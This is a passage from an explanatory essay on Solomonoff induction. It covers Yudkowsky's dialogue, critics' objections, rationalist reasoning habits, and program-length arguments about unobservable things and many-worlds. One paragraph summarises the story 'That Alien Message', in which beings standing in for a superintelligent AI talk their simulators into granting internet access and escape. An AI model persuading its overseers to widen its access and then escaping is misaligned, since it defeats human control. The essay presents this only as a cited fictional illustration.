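4. A is therefore at least n bits behind C after n bits. Since n can be as large as one likes, there is no limit to how far A falls behind.

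If A's program is 1,000 bits long and the extra instructions take 50, then after a million bits A has lost at least a million, C has lost none, and Solomonoff induction has lost at most about 1,050.

One can define a sequence that defeats Solomonoff induction in the same way, but no program can generate it, because no program can compute the rule's predictions. The guarantee still holds because computable predictors also do badly on that sequence. The rule loses at least n bits on the first n bits of the sequence, so a predictor with a program of k bits must lose at least n − k bits.

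So the rule must be uncomputable to have the property that makes it a candidate standard. A version that runs on a real computer can have a similar guarantee against a restricted set of predictors, but never against all computable ones. Neth relies on the same fact to object to defending the rule by pointing to its approximations, as described in the previous section.

### Blueprint, yardstick or source of insight

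People who call Solomonoff induction the gold standard for reasoning may mean that it is a design for building AI, a way to judge reasoners, or a source of insights that also apply to limited reasoners. Yudkowsky rejected the first claim and defended the other two.

The tutorial partly supports the blueprint. Altair writes that checking every hypothesis is certainly not how the first true AI will operate, but that a fast and accurate approximation would put researchers well on their way to it. One suggestion is to generate programs at random, keep those whose output comes closest to the data, vary them and repeat. Yudkowsky regarded attempts to build AI by approximating the rule as a dead end. He thought that much of the difficulty of intelligence lies in computing things efficiently, and did not expect this sort of search to find efficient ways to reason. In the dialogue, Blaine says that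 the rule provides no firm recipe for approximating it with a limited computer or a human brain.

Blaine treats Solomonoff induction as a standard for judging reasoning. Ashley describes a website whose author gives a 10 per cent prior probability to the claim that Canada is planning to invade the United States, and asks whether Solomonoff induction would show that this is a mathematical error. Blaine answers that, once someone has chosen a universal machine, the rule assigns the invasion a definite probability. To find it, one would have to supply everything the person has ever seen and heard as raw data, then calculate how likely that data is to continue with, for example, a news headline announcing the invasion. Nobody can do this calculation, so it can't be used to settle the dispute about the 10 per cent. Blaine hopes the website's author could still learn from the general advice that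 the ideal suggests.

Blaine offers seventeen pieces of such advice. One is that simplicity and fit to the evidence can both be measured in bits, so a gain in one can make up for a loss in the other. Another is to predict with all the explanations that fit, rather than only the best one. A third is that an idea that follows from simple rules and fits the data deserves no extra penalty for seeming weird.

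Ashley repeatedly asks whether these lessons need the rule. When Blaine proves that very complicated hypotheses must have small priors, Ashley points out that the proof works for any way of counting complications. Blaine replies that Yudkowsky found the argument while thinking about Solomonoff induction, and that a theory deserves credit for inspiring a simpler argument. A commenter complained that Blaine had said who invented the argument without answering Ashley's objection. The complaint is fair. The claim about insight can be modest, since a theory may lead people to good ideas without being needed to justify them.

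Yudkowsky's stronger claim depends on distinguishing laws, which apply whether or not anyone uses them, from tools, which people choose to suit the job. The AI safety researcher Richard Ngo (2020), in *Against strong bayesianism*, quotes Yudkowsky as writing that Bayesian probability theory will explain where any approximation succeeds and fails, even when nobody can compute the best answer. On this view, scientists may use any statistical method that works, and Bayesian probability theory explains why it works.

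A commenter on Ngo's essay compared the rule to the Carnot engine, the most efficient heat engine that physics allows. Writing the equations of thermodynamics on a car's engine won't improve it, but the equations do limit its efficiency. For an engine working between 600 and 300 degrees above absolute zero, the limit is 50 per cent. The guarantee is a similar limit, because no predictor with a 1,000-bit program can beat the rule by more than 1,000 bits. The comparison is weaker as a guide to improvement, because a forecaster can't calculate how far a forecast falls short of Solomonoff induction, while an engineer can calculate the Carnot limit, see how far an engine falls short, and learn from the formula that a hotter source would help.

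### Whether the chess comparison is fair

In a comment on Yudkowsky's dialogue, gjm objected that Shannon had done much more for chess than Solomonoff did for reasoning. The full tree of chess games is enormous but finite. Shannon also described a second method, which looks a few moves ahead and estimates how good the resulting positions are, and 1950 hardware could have carried it out to some extent. Even a machine like those Charles Babbage designed in Poe's day could have looked a couple of moves ahead and beaten some beginners, which would have been enough to refute Poe. Solomonoff's method needs infinite computing power, so someone who doubts that a machine can reason from evidence can reply that no possible machine could use it.

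Solomonoff induction could be restricted to programs up to some maximum length, but gjm thinks that any maximum large enough to be useful would still require far too much computation, even for a computer made from the whole observable universe. There are about 10^301 strings of 1,000 bits, the length of a short sentence of text, while the observable universe has about 10^80 atoms.

Another commenter disagreed, citing the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, where people can look up a run of numbers and find rules that generate it. Mathematicians find the encyclopedia useful, and one could view it as a cut-down Solomonoff inductor. However, people chose its rules because they had come up in mathematics. The encyclopedia shows that a good list of hypotheses is useful, but not that cutting down the list of all programs would produce one.

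Rathmanner and Hutter had anticipated part of the dispute. They argue that it makes little practical difference whether a problem is uncomputable or merely far too large, because either way people need a workable approximation. But they concede that useful approximations may be more likely when a problem is merely too large. That concession matters because Blaine himself says that Solomonoff induction is harder to approximate than chess.

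The commenter John Maxwell raised a different doubt about the analogy. With unlimited computing power, one could sort a list by trying every order until one was correct. Twenty items have about 2.4 × 10^18 orders, while an ordinary sorting method needs fewer than a hundred comparisons and works on different principles. Solomonoff induction may be wasteful in the same way, and practical reasoning may look nothing like it. Another commenter replied that trying every order is still much better than not knowing how to sort a list at all.

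That reply defends Blaine's point about confusion but does not support the blueprint. gjm's conclusion seems about right. gjm lists several stages between having no idea how to do something and having a program that runs on real hardware, each of which may need a comparable advance in understanding. Solomonoff reached the first, a method that works with infinite computing power. gjm was still willing to treat shorter programs as a promising guide to which explanations are right.

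### Whether good reasoners resemble the rule

In *When does rationality-as-search have nontrivial implications?* (2018), the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist disputed the inference from the guarantee to the claim about good reasoning. Many theories of ideal rationality begin with a set of strategies that real agents could follow. They define the ideal as searching the whole set and following the strategies that do best, or an average that favours them. This is bound to do well because the search can use any good strategy in the set. But the search itself is usually not in the set. In Solomonoff induction, the strategies are computable predictors, and the search through them is uncomputable.

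Any reasoner that someone could build is itself one of the computable programs that Solomonoff induction averages over. If it averages several models and penalises complicated ones, it does so within that single program. The ideal therefore adds only the benefit of doing these things uncomputably. nostalgebraist compares calling a good reasoner an approximation to the rule with calling a strong chess player an approximation to the advice "consult all possible chess players, then weight their moves by past performance". The player may make the moves that the advice would produce without consulting anyone.

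One reply was that cutting an ideal search short can work very well, as it does in chess. nostalgebraist answered that the same ideal can be described in many ways, each with its own cut-down versions, and that some of these work far better than others. For example, the series 4 − 4/3 + 4/5 − 4/7 … and the series 3 + 4/(2·3·4) − 4/(4·5·6) + 4/(6·7·8) … both converge to π. After ten terms the first gives about 3.0418 and the second about 3.1418, so the first error is roughly 400 times larger. Because both series converge to π, their convergence can't explain why the second is so much more accurate after ten terms.

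Another critic of nostalgebraist argued that an ideal helps people find out what has gone wrong. In computer vision, working out exactly how a camera is moving through a scene is very hard, but it takes little computation if one assumes the scene changes only in certain simple ways. When the system fails, its designers know which assumption to check first.

Context tree weighting, which Rathmanner and Hutter regard as a very efficient approximation to the universal prior, provides some support for both sides. It averages over all predictors of a certain kind, in which the probability of the next bit depends only on the last few bits. Even if these predictors look back at most five bits, there are 458,330 ways to divide the recent past into cases, but a single data structure gives their exact weighted average quickly. If the method misses a pattern that reaches further back, the limit on how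 far its predictors look back is clearly the reason. But its speed comes from the special structure of this small set of predictors, not from its resemblance to Solomonoff induction, and it began as a method for compressing data.

Ashley makes a similar point near the end of Yudkowsky's dialogue. Natural selection produced human intelligence, but population genetics does not explain how intelligence works. Similarly, the mixture may come to favour programs that reason well without its own rule containing all the principles of good reasoning. Blaine concedes that Solomonoff induction leads to good reasoning but is not the whole of it, which gives up the claim that the rule completely defines good reasoning. Bensinger went further and argued that the ideal itself was wrong, even for a reasoner with unlimited computing power.

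Ngo uses Blockhead, the philosopher Ned Block's imaginary machine, to illustrate the gap between matching the results of reasoning and actually reasoning. Blockhead is a gigantic table of answers, and Ngo's version contains the best action for every possible sequence of inputs in the next million years. It would act like a perfect superintelligence, yet studying it would reveal little about how to think, because it only looks things up. Ngo suspects that an ideal reasoner who simulates every possible universe is uninformative for the same reason. The comparison is a little harsh, since Solomonoff induction has a short definition and learns from data, whereas someone would have to fill in Blockhead's table in advance. Still, both show that a process can produce the best possible output and be useless to a limited reasoner.

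### When imitating the ideal makes things worse

Even if the rule is the right ideal, a limited reasoner may do worse by copying it. Ngo argues this through an invented conversation in which Alice tries to be more like an ideal Bayesian and Bob, who recommended it, repeatedly corrects her. An ideal reasoner has already drawn every conclusion from old evidence, so Alice proposes never to reconsider old evidence. An ideal reasoner considers every hypothesis, so she asks how much time to spend on hypotheses about evil demons. An ideal reasoner also gains nothing from making predictions before a test, because it can update just as well afterwards, so Alice proposes to skip making them. Bob explains that advance predictions protect people from making up excuses once they know the result.

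One part of the ideal may be safe only in combination with the others. Suppose someone gives equal priors to just two hypotheses about a coin, that it lands heads 40 per cent of the time or 70 per cent, when the coin is in fact fair. After 50 heads in 100 tosses, Bayes' rule favours the 40 per cent hypothesis by about 800 to 1, so this person is almost certain of a false hypothesis. Solomonoff induction can apply Bayes' rule in full because its mixture also includes a program for a fair coin. Someone with a short list of hypotheses should keep some doubt in case they are all wrong, and Bob ends up giving Alice similar advice.

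Blaine and Ashley run into the same problem when they discuss memory. An ideal reasoner never expects to do worse by taking more evidence into account. Ashley asks whether forgetting some evidence might help, and Blaine agrees that this makes sense for anyone with limited computing power.

A defender can reply that the theory explains these failures. It identifies the missing hypothesis in the coin example and explains why forgetting would be a mistake for a reasoner with no limits. This is a good defence of the rule as a law, but it is less help to someone deciding how many hypotheses to consider or what to forget, because only reasoners with limits face those questions. In its later work on logical induction, MIRI tried to describe what a computable reasoner should do.

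Ngo (2024), in *Why I'm not a Bayesian*, also objects to describing ideal reasoning as assigning probabilities to statements that are simply true or false. If a friend says that humanity will be extinct in a hundred years, it's unclear whether descendants genetically engineered into another species would count as humanity surviving. Ngo would allow degrees of truth and have people judge whole models of the world instead of separate statements. The researcher John Wentworth replied that a Bayesian can treat the meaning of "extinct" as one more unknown and gather evidence about it. Ngo was not persuaded, though he later called most formal theories of degrees of truth pretty useless and said that his main point was about models.

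This objection applies less directly to Solomonoff induction, because its hypotheses are already whole programs that predict data. But the problem remains when someone uses it to judge an everyday belief. To calculate the probability of human extinction, for example, one first has to decide which future observations would count as extinction, which the rule doesn't specify.

In 2020, Ngo advised keeping the useful ideas associated with Bayesianism and judging each on its merits. A commenter replied that Bayesianism deserves some credit for its record of producing good ideas. Ngo answered that this record is in question, since people may have found the ideas elsewhere and connected them to the theory later.

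Another commenter described a case in which a theoretical standard helped find a real mistake. Programmers at a large company had adjusted a spelling and grammar checker for years without realising that it combined a prior with evidence. The commenter worked this out from the code and noticed two exponents that differed for no good reason. The difference had seemed to improve the results only because some test data had leaked into the training data, and fixing this improved the checker considerably. However, the standard was Bayes' rule, and the repair did not require a universal prior or a count of program lengths.

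## Habits of thought it encouraged among rationalists

The programmers who repaired that grammar checker needed only Bayes' rule, and most of the habits of thought that rationalists connect with the ideal also require nothing more. Yudkowsky taught four in essays written between 2005 and 2009: counting evidence in bits, ignoring hypotheses that nothing has singled out, treating an explanation as a bet, and expecting an ideal mind to need very little data. Only the last depends on Solomonoff induction, and it has the weakest support.

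### Counting evidence in bits

In 1919 the astronomer Arthur Eddington led expeditions to test general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by observing a solar eclipse. A journalist asked Einstein what he would do if the observations contradicted the theory. He replied that he would feel sorry for the good Lord, because the theory was correct. Yudkowsky's *Einstein's Arrogance* (2007) argues that this reply was less foolhardy than it sounds.

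Suppose there are 100 million equally probable hypotheses, one of which is true. It takes about 27 bits of evidence to give the true one a probability above 50 per cent. A test that a false hypothesis passes only one time in a million provides about 20 bits, which would still leave about a hundred false candidates. So nobody can expect to find the right hypothesis with much less than 27 bits, even by a hunch. Since Einstein did find the right equations, Yudkowsky infers that he already had enough evidence to single them out.

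He also thinks it unlikely that Einstein had only just enough evidence. Going from even odds to 99 per cent takes fewer than seven more bits, so the range in which someone has found the right theory but should still seriously doubt it is narrow. Einstein probably had far more than the minimum, because brains use evidence inefficiently.

Hanson objected that most theorists who believe they have the right theory are wrong, so Einstein could have just been lucky. If the known observations supply 17 bits, they cut the 100 million hypotheses to about 760. If 760 physicists each adopt a different one, one of them will be right and become famous, with no better grounds than the other 759. Another commenter suspected that something like this had happened, with Einstein putting his faith in one branch of mathematics while dozens or hundreds of other physicists probably put theirs in others.

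The count of bits is correct and a useful check on hunches. But it only measures how much evidence people need before they can expect to be right, and someone who turns out to be right may have had less evidence and guessed well. Judging how confident Einstein should have been before the eclipse would require knowing how often theories reached in the same way proved correct.

Bayes' rule is enough for all of this. The essay goes beyond it in one place, where it equates the evidence needed with the complexity of the hypothesis and imagines general relativity as a "29.3-bit hypothesis". The figure can mean a prior probability of about 1 in 660 million. If it means the length of a program, the argument also depends on the universal prior and the choice of machine.

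### Ignoring hypotheses that nothing has singled out

*Privileging the Hypothesis* (Yudkowsky, 2009) applies the same arithmetic to deciding which hypotheses deserve attention. In its example, someone commits a murder in a town of a million people and leaves almost no clues. A detective proposes investigating Mortimer Q. Snodgrass, only because he could have done it. Two other detectives name enemies of their own, one with black hair and one with blonde. A witness then says the killer had brown hair. Mortimer has brown hair, so the police decide he is guilty.

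If half the town has brown hair, the witness has supplied one bit of evidence, raising the probability that Mortimer is guilty from one in a million to one in 500,000. Reaching even odds would take about 20 bits in total. He looks guilty because the police have compared him with two other people instead of the whole town.

Yudkowsky gives a second example, in which one of a billion boxes contains a diamond and each detector reading provides one bit of evidence. Narrowing the search to about ten boxes takes 27 bits, and giving one box a better than even chance takes only four more. Nearly nine-tenths of the evidence is therefore needed just to produce a shortlist. Someone who puts a hypothesis on the shortlist without that evidence has skipped most of the argument, and listeners tend to treat anything on the list as a serious contender. Yudkowsky's main targets were intelligent design and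 the rivals of his preferred interpretation of quantum mechanics.

One reader doubted that this was a fallacy, since thinking about a hypothesis is not a logical error and misleads people only because of their biases. Another replied that speech recognition programs have almost the same problem, because once an interpretation of a sound is on their list, they choose it much more often than its real probability warrants. Any reasoner with a short list seems to be at risk. Solomonoff induction considers every computable hypothesis from the start, so the ideal reasoner does not need this rule. A limited reasoner can apply it with Bayes' rule and a rough count of the alternatives. Program length is relevant only to the essay's further suggestion that more complicated claims should require more work before anyone raises them.

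Taken literally, the rule is too strict. Police who compare a DNA sample with everyone in town are investigating Mortimer without any evidence against him, but they aren't privileging him, because they treat everyone alike. They still have to account for the number of people they test. If the test wrongly matches one person in a million, they should expect it to match about one innocent person in a town of a million.

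### Treating an explanation as a bet

Yudkowsky's *A Technical Explanation of Technical Explanation* (2005) begins with a fable in which a teacher turns around a metal plate next to a hot radiator before some physics students come in. The students touch the plate and find that the side near the radiator is cool and the far side is warm. Asked why, they suggest air currents or strange patterns of metal in the plate. None of them writes that the result seemed impossible. They had explanations ready for any result, so they learned nothing from those explanations.

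The essay's remedy is to treat probability as a limited supply to be spread over the possible outcomes in advance. In its example, a light flashes red, blue or green, and a player divides a dollar of play money among the colours before each flash. The experimenter then pays real money according to how much the player bet on the colour that came up.

Paying players exactly what they bet on the colour that comes up would reward dishonesty. If red comes up 60 per cent of the time and the other two colours 20 per cent each, honest bets of 60, 20 and 20 cents earn 44 cents on average, while putting the whole dollar on red earns 60. Yudkowsky wants a score that is highest on average for honest bets and gives the same total whether one scores two flashes separately or together. A player who gives 60 per cent to the first result and then 25 per cent to the second has given 15 per cent to the pair,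 so the scores have to add up when the probabilities multiply. The logarithm of the probability, which is log loss with the sign reversed, has this property. In bits, the two scores are −0.74 and −2, which add up to −2.74, the score for 15 per cent.

A later example in the essay concerns the last two digits of the price of a bag of walnuts. One theory gives a probability of 90 per cent to 51. A vaguer theory gives 90 per cent to the fifties as a whole, or 9 per cent to each number. If the price ends in 51, both theories predicted it, but the result favours the precise one by ten to one. If three prices end in 52, 51 and 58, their joint probability is about 1 in 1,400 under the vague theory and less than one in a million under the precise one.

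A vague theory can therefore beat a precise one, and Yudkowsky gives a historical example. Nineteenth-century physicists calculated that the Sun could not have burned for more than about 40 million years, which seemed too short for evolution. Biologists had only a rough expectation that life needed much longer, but they were right. The physicists were wrong because nobody yet knew about nuclear reactions. Rough predictions can also add up to strong evidence. A theory that assigns 80 per cent probability to its answers to yes-or-no questions, and is right that often, gains on average 0.28 bits per question over someone who always says 50 per cent, or 28 bits over a hundred questions.

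All this needs only Bayes' rule, and the essay handles even the rigged coin without counting program lengths. It spreads a 1 per cent prior probability of rigging evenly over the 1,024 possible sequences of ten tosses. The rigging hypothesis that matches the results then fits them 1,024 times better than the fair coin does, which raises its probability only back to about 1 per cent.

In practice, a theory stated in words doesn't come with probabilities, so people have to decide for themselves what it would have predicted. Yudkowsky grants that some hypotheses may be so vague that only a superhuman intelligence could calculate how vague they are. The essay therefore recommends making predictions before seeing the result, as does Bob in Ngo's invented conversation.

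### Expecting an ideal mind to need very little data

Yudkowsky's story *That Alien Message* (2008) takes place on an Earth where the average IQ is 140 and people like Einstein are common. One night the stars begin to flicker, one each second, in a pattern of bright and dim. The flickers stop after a month and a half, having encoded 4,194,304 bits that form a picture of 512 by 256 cells. A second picture arrives ten years later, then a third. From these pictures people work out much of the physics of a universe with five dimensions of space, and they eventually conclude that its rather unintelligent inhabitants are running the Earth as a simulation. The humans talk the inhabitants into giving them internet access, and escape. Only three days pass for the inhabitants between their first conversation with the humans and the escape.

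The humans in the story stand for a superintelligent AI, and the dim aliens stand for us. Yudkowsky's moral is that even Einstein used nowhere near all the information in what he saw. He claims that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity by the third frame, though it might rank Newton's theory higher. It might guess general relativity from the first frame if it saw how a blade of grass bends.

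Yudkowsky agrees with the common objection that a finite amount of data can reveal only so much, but he thinks the limit is far higher than people imagine. On average, one bit can eliminate at most half of the remaining probability. If half the probability lies with hypotheses that predict a 0 and half with hypotheses that predict a 1, either result eliminates half. If 99 per cent lies with those that predict a 0, a 1 would eliminate nearly everything, but it is so unlikely that the average eliminated is only about 2 per cent. At a rate of half per bit, a few million bits could pick out one hypothesis from a set so large that its size is a number with about a million digits. Yudkowsky suspects that not even a superintelligence would come close to the limit, though he doesn't trust himself to say what one could not do.

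Bayes' rule compares only the hypotheses someone has already listed, so it can't by itself add general relativity to the list. Solomonoff induction includes every computable theory, so it is already considering at least a computable version of general relativity before the first frame arrives. The claim is therefore trivially true of the ideal reasoner. It is interesting only for a machine with limited computing power, where it means that the theory would rank high enough for the machine to examine it.

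### What a few frames can distinguish

titotal, a pseudonymous computational physicist, tested the claim in 2023 in *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* titotal took it to mean that three frames would make Newton's law of gravity highly probable, and that one frame of an apple and one of grass would give general relativity a decently high probability. That is stronger than Yudkowsky's wording. titotal's defence of this reading was that a monkey at a typewriter could also produce the equations, so writing them down is no achievement unless the data support them.

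The first frames reveal a lot. If the apple turns slightly between two frames, the marks near its centre move further than those near its edge. Some marks disappear on one side and new ones appear on the other. These changes suggest a solid object in three dimensions. A third frame can show that the apple is speeding up, because two frames give only one speed. At 30 frames per second, three frames cover a fifteenth of a second, in which a dropped apple falls about two centimetres. But once the machine has worked out that the acceleration is constant, the twenty-first frame adds very little to the first twenty. More pixels may not help either. As titotal points out, a 400-megapixel camera is no better than a toy one if the lens cap is on.

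Newton's theory says that masses attract each other, and a video of falling apples seems to count against it. Two apples dropped side by side fall in the same direction and do not visibly approach each other. For two 100-gram apples half a metre apart, the attraction is

F = Gm²/r² = (6.67 × 10^(−11)) × 0.1² / 0.5² ≈ 2.7 × 10^(−12) newtons.

Dividing by the mass of an apple gives an acceleration of 2.7 × 10^(−11) metres per second squared. In empty space, each apple would move about 1.3 nanometres in ten seconds, and the two would take about 1.2 days to meet. titotal left out the division and got a movement about ten times smaller and a meeting time of five days, but the conclusion is the same. If each pixel covers two millimetres of the scene, it is over a million times wider than the movement. A gentle breeze pushes on an apple with about 0.02 newtons, billions of times the force of the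 attraction. To measure the attraction between two balls in a laboratory, Henry Cavendish needed a 160-kilogram ball, a specially built balance, and an enclosure to keep out wind and vibration.

The webcam does record the apple's fall towards the Earth, but many theories predict that. The camera could be on an accelerating spaceship, or the ground could pull on everything with a constant force. To explain the fall by attraction between masses, the machine would have to suppose an unseen object about 10^25 times heavier than anything in view. It would also have to work out how the force changes with distance, but over a two-metre drop the Earth's pull changes by less than one part in a million under either an inverse square law or an inverse cube law.

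Telling general relativity from Newton's theory is harder still. The classic evidence was that Mercury's orbit shifts by 43 arcseconds per century more than Newton's theory predicts, and that light grazing the Sun bends by 1.75 arcseconds. An arcsecond is 1/3600 of a degree. Astronomers needed telescopes, long records and an eclipse to measure these effects, and a video of an apple contains no comparable evidence.

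### The replies to titotal

One commenter pointed out that in everyday conditions general relativity predicts almost exactly the same force as Newton's law. Evidence for one is therefore evidence for the other, and the frames don't change the prior odds between them. If the program for general relativity is 100 bits longer, general relativity stays 2^100 times less probable however many apples the machine observes. If the program is shorter, general relativity is more probable from the start.

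The commenter thought Newton's theory and general relativity might be about equally simple, because Einstein's equations fit on one line for anyone familiar with curved geometry. titotal answered that Newton's law needs fewer symbols and less code, and that a programmer simulating a falling apple would use neither theory and just write in a constant downward force. The commenter objected that this confuses how easy a theory is to compute with how simple it is to state. titotal eventually granted that general relativity could count as the simpler theory for someone who knew what Einstein knew about light and electromagnetism, but doubted that this held for a machine that had seen only three frames. The commenter chose not to defend the claim about three frames.

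Another reply was that a program that outputs the frames has to specify a planet, an apple on it and a camera pointed at the apple, as well as the laws of physics. It also needs a bridge hypothesis, which links a reasoner's experiences, in this case the pixels, to physical states of the world. The commenter who raised this expected the bridge hypothesis to take far more bits than the laws, so that AIXI would prefer more complicated laws if they made the connection simpler. Someone else guessed that the laws would fit in a kilobyte and the rest in about a megabyte, and that a gigabyte of video might be enough to find them. Nobody had measured any of these lengths, and a gigabyte is far more data than three ordinary webcam frames.

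Some readers hoped that a machine could learn more from the light in the pictures than from the motion. They suggested that shadows, colours and the water drops on the apple might lead it to the laws of electromagnetism, and from there to relativity. titotal replied that a webcam records only three totals of light for each pixel, taken through colour filters that the machine has no information about, and that a spectrum can't be recovered from three totals. One of these readers agreed that the problem would be much harder without a spectrograph.

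Others argued that the apple's existence was itself evidence, since a universe with only Newton's laws could not produce apples or anyone to photograph them. titotal had anticipated this argument by using two computer-generated pictures, made with software that contained neither theory of gravity. A commenter answered that such software is more complicated than the laws of physics, so Solomonoff induction should prefer a universe in which apples grow. That is a fair point about the ideal, but a machine would need an enormous amount of computation to make up for the missing data by working out which laws lead to apples and photographers.

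titotal's calculations are convincing against the strong reading of the claim. The milder reading survives mainly because it asks so little of the frames, which can't tell the two theories apart. Yudkowsky is probably right that people waste most of the information in what they see. But how much a picture can settle depends on which questions its contents bear on, and its size in bits is a poor guide to that. His story makes the same qualification when it notes that a bit reveals nothing about a quantity with which it has no correlation.

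### How far the habits spread

LessWrong has kept these essays in circulation. Members reread Yudkowsky's posts in order in 2011 and 2012. A reading group at Lighthaven, a Berkeley venue run by the organisation behind LessWrong, listed *Einstein's Arrogance* for meetings in November 2024 and February 2026. The site's wiki has an entry called *Amount of Evidence*, which explains how to measure evidence in bits or decibels, and another in which Yudkowsky and Nesov define privileging the hypothesis as a standard fallacy. An animated version of *That Alien Message* came out in 2024, and an introduction to AI alignment linked to the story in December 2025. A retrospective on the field linked to *Einstein's Arrogance* in August 2026.

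Links to a text are evidence that people read it, but not that they agreed with it. titotal's post links to the story it criticises, and Ngo's *Why I'm not a Bayesian* links to *Einstein's Arrogance*. More generally, texts show what people taught, but people may not have reasoned that way. Someone can know that a hypothesis needs 27 bits of evidence and still trust a hunch without calculating how much evidence supports it.

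The community mostly taught Bayes' rule. Abram Demski's *Toward a New Technical Explanation of Technical Explanation* describes the 2005 essay and the Sequences, Yudkowsky's long series of posts on reasoning, as an attempt to improve people's beliefs with the Bayesian account, the best technical account then available. Demski was a researcher at MIRI, so this is an insider's view.

Readers' comments give a little evidence about the fourth habit. One person who had read much of LessWrong in 2017 remembered Yudkowsky claiming that a superintelligence could work out physics from one video frame of an apple in mid-fall, and had come to think this "somewhere between deeply magical and utter nonsense". Another replied that the feat seemed barely superhuman. Both were discussing a stronger claim than the one in the story, where the machine only arrives at a hypothesis. One of titotal's critics did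 use the ideal to reason about real machines, recommending AIXI as a rough guide to what a superintelligence would do, instead of imagining a clever human with a physics problem.

Ngo had named this way of thinking in a September 2018 essay, *Realism about rationality*, and described it as common in the rationalist community. *Something like realism about rationality*, a wiki page on the debate, quotes him as saying that it treats reasoning and intelligence as "more like momentum than like fitness". In ordinary mechanics, the momentum of any moving object is exactly its mass times its velocity, whereas biological fitness depends on the organism and its surroundings, and no short formula predicts which animals will thrive. Ngo's doubts about this mindset were closely tied to his doubts about MIRI's mathematical work on idealised agents. He later wrote that the core of the disagreement was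 how much we can learn from the limit of arbitrarily high intelligence about the AI systems that people are actually worried about.

One reader defended the mindset by comparing it to early astronomy, arguing that people who assumed planets follow a simple rule had a better approach than people who expected only approximations and exceptions, even though their first guess, circles, was wrong. Another critic called Ngo's description a straw man, because someone could reject realism about rationality entirely and still value MIRI's research. The two sides don't agree on what the dispute is about, which is why the wiki page has "something like" in its title.

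Ngo has since changed his mind "dramatically" and says he now basically endorses something very close to the view he criticised. His essay is still useful evidence that the mindset was common, though it rests on one member's impression rather than a survey.

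## Using program length to judge what cannot be observed

Yudkowsky has also applied program length to questions that no observation could settle, because the rival theories predict the same data. In 2008 he argued that people should believe a spaceship still exists after it has travelled forever out of reach, and that they shouldn't reject the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics for implying countless unseen worlds. He is right about the spaceship, though the argument hardly needs program length. He is also right that a theory isn't complicated just because it implies many worlds. But this doesn't establish that the worlds exist, because Solomonoff induction tests programs only by the observations they output.

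### Things that follow from known laws

In *Belief in the Implied Invisible*, Yudkowsky imagines sending a photon into one of the voids between clusters of galaxies. Because the expansion of the universe is speeding up, after a certain time the photon can never again affect anyone on Earth, so nobody could check whether it still existed. He thinks it would be silly to conclude that the photon vanishes at that moment, in violation of the conservation of energy.

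A note added to the essay explains why this matters. Suppose people could launch a spaceship at nearly the speed of light to found a colony in a distant cluster of galaxies. By the time it arrived, the expansion of the universe would prevent any message from getting back. Whether the launch is worth the effort depends on whether the colonists will exist, even though no one on Earth will ever observe them.

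Yudkowsky argues that Occam's razor favours the ship's continued existence, even though a universe without the ship contains fewer things. Solomonoff induction counts the length of a program and ignores the memory and time it uses. A program with the laws of motion for one galaxy can run a billion galaxies with the same code, but it needs an extra instruction to make the ship vanish. If that instruction takes 20 bits, the prior probability of the disappearance falls by a factor of about a million.

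The number of things does matter when a theory has to specify them one by one. *Decoherence is Simple*, another of Yudkowsky's 2008 essays, gives the example of two friends explaining an amazing billiards shot. One theory needs ten particular collisions between ten particular balls, and the other needs five. The longer list counts against the first theory because each detail could have been different, and the probability is divided among the alternatives. By contrast, a thermometer reading of 22 degrees doesn't require any particular arrangement of the air molecules in the room, so the number of molecules doesn't make the reading less probable.

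Yudkowsky also appeals to history. People once invoked Occam's razor against the idea that hazy patches called nebulae were distant galaxies, because that would mean so many more stars. The universe has repeatedly turned out to be bigger than people thought, so a razor that penalised size would have a poor record. That record is good evidence about theories that astronomers could later test, but weaker evidence about things that nobody can ever observe, since no one can compile a record of successes and failures for those.

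Some rival measures also penalize computation, for example by adding the logarithm of a program's running time to its length. In Yudkowsky's dialogue on Solomonoff induction, Blaine objects that this would practically rule out quantum mechanics. As far as anyone knows, an ordinary computer would need around 2^1,000,000 steps to simulate a quantum computer with a million quantum bits. The base-2 logarithm of that number is a million, so a universe that allowed such a machine would start with a penalty of a million bits. Ashley, who had earlier wondered whether the universe might be limited in how much it computes, accepts this objection.

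Yudkowsky's main distinction is between implied and additional invisible things. The photon's survival follows from laws that already have enormous support, so believing in it adds nothing to those laws. The claim that the Flying Spaghetti Monster ate the photon, or even that the photon hit an unseen speck of dust, is additional and needs its own support. Yudkowsky first thought he believed in the photon because its survival was simpler than its disappearance. On reflection, he decided that he was assigning the probability to the laws, which imply that the photon survives.

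This argument is convincing, and it doesn't require anyone to measure a program. The ship might vanish at the horizon, a light year beyond it or a million years later, and nothing favours one of these exceptions over the others. But the argument assumes that the laws describe the world itself, not only what people observe. One reader of the essay saw no point in arguing about anything that could never be observed, because it makes no difference to anyone's experience. The decision about the colony is the best answer to that reader. In *The Fabric of Real Things*, Yudkowsky later describes the spaceship's survival as true but not testable.

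### Many worlds

Quantum mechanics describes a particle by a wavefunction, which covers all the states the particle could be in. Before a measurement, the wavefunction may combine two results, "up" and "down", but the experimenter sees only one. Collapse theories explain this by adding that the wavefunction randomly loses every result but one. In the many-worlds interpretation, the wavefunction keeps both results and the experimenter becomes part of the combination, so one version of the experimenter sees "up" and another sees "down". The two branches almost completely stop affecting each other, which physicists call decoherence.

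In *Decoherence is Simple*, Yudkowsky calls it "bad math" to use Occam's razor against the extra worlds of the many-worlds interpretation, as critics often do. The worlds follow from the same compact laws that govern single particles, so they don't have to be listed individually. He compares the interpretation to the theory that a gram of hydrogen contains six hundred billion trillion atoms, which is much easier to believe than a theory with six hundred billion trillion separate laws.

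That removes an objection without giving a reason to prefer many worlds. Blaine gives a reason in the later dialogue, where he says that a collapse theory reduces the universe's memory and running time but needs an extra line of code to prune the branches that nobody can detect. In *Why Many-Worlds is not like Copernicanism*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes a related argument by supporters such as the physicist David Deutsch. They compare the interpretation to Copernicus's astronomy, as a larger picture of the universe that follows from Occam's razor and some observed facts. As his title indicates, Aaronson rejects the comparison.

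The difficulty with Blaine's argument is that a program in Solomonoff induction has to output what an observer sees, and a complete set of worlds is not what anyone sees. Suppose an experimenter makes n measurements, each equally likely to give a 0 or a 1, and writes down the results. On a collapse theory the laws leave the results to chance, so the program must also contain n bits that state them. A many-worlds program generates all 2^n branches from the laws alone, but it must then output the record from one branch, and picking out that branch takes n bits. The total lengths are:

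| Program | Length in bits |
|---|---|
| Collapse | shared laws + collapse rule + n |
| Many worlds | shared laws + rule for reading one branch + n |

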